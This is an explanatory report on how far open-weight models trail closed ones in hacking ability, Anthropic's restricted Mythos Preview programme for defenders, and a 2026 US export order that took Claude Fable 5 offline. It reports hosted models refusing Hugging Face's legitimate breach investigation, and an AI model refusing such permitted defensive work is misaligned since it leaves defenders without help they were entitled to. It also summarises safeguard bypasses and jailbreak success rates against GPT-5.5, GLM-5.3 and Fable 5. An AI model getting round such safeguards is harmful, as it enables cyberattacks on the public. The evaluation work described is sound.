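The capability lag is the time between the first model to reach a level of ability and a later model that matches it. To measure it for open-weight models, researchers take an open model's test score and find the first closed model that scored at least as high. The measured lag depends on the tests, the models and the start date used.

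*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills, down from six to ten in 2025. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that need ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models released four months before it on these tasks. The institute also tested models on simulated company networks, where they had to plan and carry out a whole attack. The attack on one network required 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on that network as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

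AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders that a real attacker would face. It also made no special effort to get the open models to perform at their best, so its results probably understate their abilities a little.

The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It tested the closed models with the developers' outer filters off, so that a blocked answer would not count as a lack of ability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the closed models in hacking and six months behind overall.

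Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of general ability. In October 2025 it estimated that open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months and 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was longer on its hacking index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 in October, a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. By then the leading closed models had reached 171.

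The newest measurement, Raschka's from 3 December 2026, uses an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

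| Measurement | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Complete simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
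| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The estimates differ partly because they count back from different dates. AISI counts from the day an open model came out, while Mantell and Stewart count from October, some time after GLM-5.3's release. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Raschka's figures at launch show no steady trend, with lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

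The choice of tests matters at least as much. On a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 81. On a private set that neither developer could have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Public questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. A test can also be too easy to separate the models, as with one set of mathematics problems on which both got almost everything right. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every test belongs to a particular era and that no single set can compare models across all eras. It also points out that hardly anyone used R1 for paid work despite its scores, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic's models profitable.

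Even a precise lag in months can mislead, because the same lag means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by an advocate of open models, estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. If that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If it doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

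All these measurements leave out models that companies have not released. A developer has usually had a model for weeks or months before the public sees it, so the true gap between the best closed and open models is larger than the published figures. For example, if a company finishes a model two months before releasing it, an open model that matches it four months after release is six months behind the company. But outside defenders can't use the time before release to prepare unless the company gives them early access.

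The measured lag shows how long ago the leading models reached the abilities that open models have now, but it does not predict when open models will match today's leaders. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would soon repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

### Downloading a model and running it

The weights of a large model are of little use without the hardware to run them. R1's 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, while a good home graphics card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. R1 uses only about 37 billion of its weights for each word, which saves computation, but the machine still has to keep all of them available. A server with eight large data-centre chips can hold them all.

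Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, needs far more hardware. Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. At an illustrative rent of $3 an hour each, they would cost $192 an hour, or about $138,000 a month. Moonshot's recommendation is for running the model efficiently, often for many users at once. A determined person could use fewer chips and accept slow answers or a compressed version, but running the model would still be well beyond the means of most individuals. Commey suggests that the restriction on such a model ends only when a person has both the weights and whatever else is needed to use them.

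Most users avoid this problem by renting access from a company that runs open models. Fireworks, one such company, processes more than 40 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. These hosts spread the cost of hardware across many customers, so a single job can be very cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The estimates use the developers' advertised prices, and actual computing costs may differ.

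Companies that host open-weight models can refuse customers and watch for abuse, much as closed developers can. However, a customer refused by one host can try another, perhaps in a different country, and an organisation with its own servers doesn't need a host.

The hardware barrier also weakens with time. An August 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the leading models from at most a year earlier. Companies and governments can therefore use the very large open models first, and individuals can run models of similar ability some months later.

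### The case for open weights and the case against

Open weights let a hospital or law firm use a model without sending its records to anyone. The owner of a copy can adapt it, and no supplier can change it, raise its price or withdraw it. Researchers can look inside the model, which AISI's staff need to do for some of their safety work. Open models also increase competition. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model came within three points of the leading closed model on one index, at 60 per cent of the price. It also describes farmers in East Africa who identify cassava diseases using a model that runs on their phones without a signal. However, none of the 16 prominent open models that Mozilla examined came with a full account of how its training data was put together.

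Releasing a model's weights is dangerous because the developer permanently gives up monitoring and recall. This makes a mistaken judgement before release much more harmful, and tests do not reliably prevent such mistakes. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The risks extend beyond hacking. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge in biology, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model of the time.

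People on both sides cite GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, then released them to everyone. The security company Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In a controlled test, the model produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, starting from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

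In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells a closed competitor, so they have an interest in this comparison. But CAISI, which has no product to sell, had already found that the earlier GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop attacks in ten tests. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

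Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly. The Firefox test partly supports him, because the defenders had already written the fix and the remaining danger came from the time it took to reach users. The test also suggests that delivering fixes sooner would work against both open and closed models.

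Commey's model helps to show who gains from a release. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is:

chance of having no substitute = e^(−λt)

Release makes a difference to that same share of the group at that point. With his illustrative rates, the share after one year is 39 per cent for sophisticated attackers, 50 per cent for ordinary defenders and close to 100 per cent for opportunists with no other route. Release therefore helps casual attackers most. But a model that needs 64 accelerators is of little use to them unless a host accepts them as customers, and built-in refusals may put off some people who lack the skill or patience to remove them. The case for openness is weakest for a dangerous model that is small, cheap to run and easy to strip of its safeguards.

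Closed models can also cause harm. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used mostly closed models to plan attacks. Anthropic's chief executive has written that open models may be riskier, but he wants safety tests for all powerful models. Such a rule would depend on what a model can do and would not affect most open models. It would need to apply before the weights are released, since nobody can enforce it on the copies afterwards.

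### American companies and Chinese models

Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so the dispute over them is also about national security. *Red Lines* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models and calls their systems a serious and growing threat to the United States.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The Record covered it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as examples, and acknowledge that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good. They consider the growing use of the models a security risk and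 warn that removing them later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models as an alternative.

An American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers need not send any data to China, and the developer cannot switch off the company's copy. This protects against the most obvious forms of foreign control. But the weights may still contain hidden flaws or political bias, which are hard to detect, and a company that builds its products around one family of models may come to depend on the developer for the next version.

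The chairs' proposal could reduce that dependence, because the government can enforce conditions on its contractors. It would do little about misuse, since those conditions would not bind criminals and the weights would remain available abroad. It would also leave some contractors with less advanced models. By Raschka's measure, a company that replaced Kimi K3.1 Pro with Amazon's Ergo in December 2026 would have given up about three months of progress, roughly the gap between Kimi and the closed model it had matched.

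## Claude Mythos Preview: a model given to defenders first

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to a few dozen organisations so that they could find and repair security flaws in important software before other models with similar capabilities became available. OpenAI had also shared the withheld GPT-2 with partners, but they only studied how people might misuse the model, while Anthropic's partners were supposed to fix the flaws that a misused model would exploit.

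### What Anthropic withheld and why

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something its makers didn't intend, such as crash a machine or read private files. An exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of it. An attacker needs both, but a defender can start repairing the software as soon as they know about the vulnerability.

Mythos Preview was good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers had fixed both flaws by the time of the announcement.

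Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits worried Anthropic more. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason for the limited release. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. It could also combine several minor flaws into one serious attack.

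Anthropic attributed these skills to the model's general ability to write code and reason. The UK's AISI came to a similar view after testing other models. If that is right, a rival will get similar abilities by improving its own general model, without copying Mythos Preview or setting out to build a hacking tool.

Anthropic said it wanted to offer models of this class to everyone once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model first. In May it added that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

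### Who got access, and on what terms

The launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the equipment makers Apple and Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They used the model as a hosted service, through Anthropic or one of three cloud platforms. They searched their own code and open-source code for flaws and tested their defences with simulated attacks.

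Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Once these ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens they sent to the model and $125 for every million it generated. Anthropic also donated $4 million to organisations that look after open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

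As with GPT-2, the developer chose who got early access. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects. The government was already trying to influence the choice. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reports that the White House urged Anthropic in April not to give more organisations access, citing national security. A post on a personal website, *AI Found 10,000 Critical Bugs. Most Still Aren't Fixed* (2026), reports that Anthropic nevertheless expanded the programme to 150 organisations in 15 countries on 2 June.

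### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 400 of that severity and 1,600 lesser bugs. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had repaired in total.

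The figures for open-source software are more complete. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 projects itself and paid six security firms to check the results. It also keeps a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which by November covered flaws of every severity found by any Claude model.

| Stage | High or critical severity, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 6,202 | 37,966 |
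| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 14 per cent of the serious flaws reported by May, and about 12 per cent of all the flaws reported by November. The November total includes 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an independent check, some of which may be false alarms. Maintainers can also fix a flaw without announcing it, so the true number of patches is probably higher.

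Repairs came only as fast as people could reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it was, write a report, and design and test a fix. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies working on their own code were much faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. A patch protects people only after they install it, and neither set of figures measures installation.

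Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's records nearly five months into the project. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he found that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while the detailed ledger behind it listed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Maintainers had fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity still considers AI very useful for finding vulnerabilities, but his comparison suggests that the number of confirmed flaws overstates how much danger the project removed.

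### How long the lead lasted

Logan Graham of Anthropic expected other companies to release models with similar powers in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The first serious rival came 16 days later, when OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April. AISI soon published a comparison.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time on separate expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. AISI also used the 32-step simulated attack on which it later tested GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10, but a difference of one success means very little with so few attempts.

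These results, which made the head start look almost worthless, came from an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the Glasswing partners received a later, much stronger version. AISI also tested a newer version and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Test | Early Mythos Preview | Newer Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
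|---|---|---|---|
| Separate expert tasks | 68.6% | – | 71.4% |
| 32-step attack on a company network | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Attack on an industrial control system | Not completed | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

Many of the tests in the first comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were too easy to separate the two models. Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of security tests, most of which measure exploit building. It estimated that the released Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. On these central estimates, GPT-5.5 was still three or four months of ordinary progress behind Mythos Preview when OpenAI released it, though the ranges overlap.

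OpenAI also limited who could use GPT-5.5's full hacking abilities. The public version had strict safeguards, and vetted defenders could apply for versions with fewer. The most capable of these, GPT-5.5-Cyber, helped defenders write test exploits for flaws they had found but still refused to steal passwords or write malware, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*. Someone familiar with the model told Axios that it was roughly as capable as Mythos.

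AISI's testers took six hours to develop a method that defeated the public version's safeguards on every malicious request in the test. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version, so a determined attacker might have got some use out of GPT-5.5 in April. An open-weight model would have been a more dependable substitute, but even in October GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed models in hacking. Anthropic's lead was thus perhaps a few months over its nearest competitor and probably about six months or longer over freely available models.

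### The chance that defenders finish first

Commey's model of delay, which treats the arrival of a substitute as random, can also estimate whether a head start is long enough. In this model, defenders finish their repairs at a rate of m per year, so they need 1/m years on average, and adversaries find a substitute at a rate of s per year. The developer releases the AI model to everyone after t years. Commey counts the head start as a success only if the defenders finish before the release and before adversaries find a substitute.

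The chance that defenders finish in a very short interval du at time u is m · e^(−mu) · du. The chance that adversaries still have no substitute at that time is e^(−su). Multiplying the two and adding up all the moments from 0 to t gives:

chance that defenders finish first = m / (m + s) · (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would win if the developer never released the model. The second is the chance that either side has finished by the release date.

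Take defenders who need three months on average (m = 4) and a head start of half a year (t = 0.5). If adversaries need a year on average to find a substitute (s = 1), the result is:

4/5 · (1 − e^(−2.5)) = 0.8 · 0.918 ≈ 73 per cent

If they need only a month (s = 12), it is:

4/16 · (1 − e^(−8)) ≈ 25 per cent

Extending the head start for ever would raise the first figure to 80 per cent but leave the second at 25, because the race against the faster adversaries is almost always decided within six months. The defenders' speed matters just as much. If they need a year instead of three months, the 73 per cent falls to 32, which is a reason to take Glasswing's slow patching seriously. Funding maintainers might have done more for security than longer secrecy.

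All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured m or s for Mythos Preview, and s = 12 is faster than any rate Commey tried. The 16 days between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are not a sound basis for estimating s, because Commey measures the time until an adversary can use an adequate substitute. A rival's guarded model counts only if the adversary can get past its safeguards.

The formula also simplifies the race. It models a single typical group of defenders, but some companies patch in days and others never do. It assumes that no early recipient leaks the model and that every repair works. It spreads the risk of a substitute evenly over time, although one open-weight release can supply thousands of people on the same day. It also leaves out attackers who learn of a flaw from its patch, as in the Firefox test of GLM-5.3.

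### Defenders who were refused

Restrictions can also hinder the people they are meant to help. In July 2026 Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. The company's staff wanted AI models to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, reconstruct what had happened and identify the stolen credentials.

Hugging Face's staff first tried leading models through commercial services. Commey recounts that these models refused because the requests contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face blamed safeguards that could not tell an investigator from an attacker, and did not name the providers. Its staff then completed the analysis with the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers, which also kept sensitive evidence away from outside companies.

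The case shows that refusals can delay defenders in an emergency, but not how often they do. Nobody ran the same investigation with a hosted model that cooperated, so it is unclear how much difference GLM-5.2 made. More lenient providers would not have changed the attacker's choice of tools. Hugging Face itself recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders have a tested model of their own in reserve.

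Commey suggests that a provider could create such a reserve without a public model, either by licensing a model to critical organisations for use on their own servers or by offering an emergency mode to responders whose identity it has checked in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI already let security professionals apply for access with fewer restrictions. Those programmes do little for organisations that have not enrolled before an attack, such as a small hospital that has never heard of them.

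Withholding a whole model shuts out more defenders than refusing individual requests does. Glasswing's partners were mostly large companies and well-known software organisations. Their repairs protect everyone who uses the repaired software, but they don't help a company whose own systems are unusual. Fifty partners also know fewer programs, languages and industries than the whole security profession does. Sophisticated attackers may meanwhile steal or build a model, so a long restriction can leave the excluded defenders at a disadvantage to them.

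Most would-be attackers, however, are not sophisticated. Casual attackers have no other route to such a model, so Commey's s is close to zero for them, and the restriction works for as long as it lasts. AISI's first tests suggest what these attackers would have gained from the model. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given access to them. The test networks had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on banks, but many real organisations have weak defences.

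Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions: permanent control, a head start for defenders followed by release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Permanent control was best in 2.5 per cent of the cases where casual misuse was least harmful, but in 38.2 per cent of those where it was most harmful. Across all combinations, a head start was best in 31.3 per cent and safeguarded open weights in 43.6 per cent. These percentages are not probabilities, and they change a lot with the range of assumptions. Still, the results show that the damage casual attackers can do is one of the main things a developer needs to estimate.

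Epoch AI's analysis of Mythos Preview gives some support to withholding this particular model. The model's clearest advance was in building exploits, the part of an attack that unskilled people find hardest. Its advantage in finding flaws was less certain, and defenders could already use other models that were good at that. Withholding it therefore probably hindered casual attackers more than ordinary defenders. Those defenders still lost a tool that could have spared them from checking false alarms, because building an exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

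### Whether it was marketing

Like OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic was accused of advertising its product by calling it dangerous. Bruce Schneier, a prominent security writer, called the project "a fantastic PR move" in his post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic asked the public to trust it without publishing the details.

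His doubts about finding flaws have some support. The maintainer of curl, a widely used and heavily tested program for transferring data, received five reports from Mythos Preview, only one of which was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. The maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than his existing tools. A start-up called AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws in Anthropic's announcement. Publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities among 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but Epoch AI points out that the partners had also started to spend far more on looking for them.

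The evidence supports Anthropic's claims about the model's ability to build exploits. AISI, which had no product to promote, found that Mythos Preview could complete attacks that no earlier model had finished. Epoch AI made a wider comparison and concluded that the model's hacking abilities were not just hype.

Some of the secrecy about details was ordinary practice, since researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Anthropic published a digital fingerprint of each finding in advance so outsiders could later check that the company had not altered the record. By November the project had led to 230 entries in the main public register of vulnerabilities and 503 advisories on GitHub. That answers part of Schneier's complaint, although Garrity's mismatched totals show that the published records were not always reliable.

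In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) thought the caution was justified, though he agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build excitement. He traced the OpenBSD fix himself and found a patch from 25 March, two weeks before the announcement. The surrounding code was up to 27 years old. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor called the project "really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The Platformer writer disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

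Anthropic may also have withheld the model because it lacked the computing power to serve such a large model to the public, a possibility raised by The Decoder. If so, it gave up little revenue by doing so, and the $100 million in credits would have cost it less than their face value. Outsiders cannot rule any of this out. But Anthropic could have been motivated by publicity, scarce chips and real concern at the same time, and the model's exploits were dangerous whichever mattered most.

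### Fable 5

On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 cost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous model for general use.

Anthropic let the public use the new model for most purposes but still reserved its hacking skills for chosen defenders. When a user asked Fable 5 about certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Glasswing members got the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

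This differs from the head start in Commey's formula, which ends when everyone gets the full model. Anthropic set no date for giving everyone the hacking skills, so the defenders' chance of finishing first depended only on their own speed and their adversaries'. Other defenders had only Opus 4.8 for security work unless Anthropic approved them for more. In October, Anthropic opened a larger programme with three levels of access, and any security team could apply.

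By then the government had stepped in as well. Later in June, a federal order had taken Fable 5 offline.

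## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the public and restricted versions of its most capable model. Anthropic, which had launched both three days earlier, switched them off for every customer that night. The public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. The United States had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

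### Eighteen days

Anthropic received the department's letter at 5.21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the order, though Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

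Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers, says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* adds that the company risked prosecution. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported the shutdown by 12.25 am. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

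The order also affected American defenders. The National Security Agency lost access to the latest version of Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed this. Some of Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 when Fable 5 returned.

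A government can therefore stop a hosted model worldwide within hours, whereas Microsoft could not recall its open voice model in 2025.

### A licence requirement by letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, usually controls exports by publishing lists of which goods, software and technical knowledge need a licence, and for which destinations. It can also privately notify one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence, using what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule.

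Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreigner in the world. In theory the company could have applied for licences, but News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes Lutnick as demanding an "individually-validated license", which is hardly practical for a product with millions of users.

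Lutnick gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item is too likely to reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

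Lawyers' main doubt was whether using a hosted model involves any export. Under the regulations, a company exports technology when it sends it abroad. It also makes a "deemed export" when it releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. But a Fable 5 user sends a prompt to a server and gets an answer back. The weights stay on the server, and the user never sees them or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model.

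The bureau's record supports that view. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In 2016 it added that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

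The first of two main arguments on the government's side is that customers can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to a slow release. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing this to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The regulations expressly leave object code out of the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from it.

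Rozenshtein (2026) makes the other argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might count as technology. This could justify controls on dangerous answers, but most of Fable 5's answers had nothing to do with weapons, and Lutnick's letter named the models rather than their outputs. Rozenshtein still considered the legal framework plausible on its face, but thought the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

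The order's scope was also a problem, because a regulation aimed at countries such as China and Russia had cut off users in Canada and Britain. Mayer Brown found some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person.

In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties also asked about the procedure, specifically whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for a letter like the department's.

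No court has resolved the objections to the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The department could send another company the same kind of letter and face the same objections.

### The dispute over the evidence

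Researchers at Amazon, which invests heavily in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported the bypass. Giving the administration's side, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when it refused. He said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had decided the matter, and said that the government had assessed the risk itself.

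According to Semafor, officials separately complained that Anthropic had given Mythos, its restricted model, to partners they considered too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That might justify limits on Mythos, but it doesn't justify taking Fable 5 away from the public.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor flaws in software. In its tests, published in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

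Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a product to defend. But it named the models, so Amazon and the government, which both had the original report, could check the result. The government has published no competing evidence. CyberScoop reports that dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable". If Anthropic's results are right, the order could not have reduced the specific danger in Amazon's report, because anyone could use one of the other models instead.

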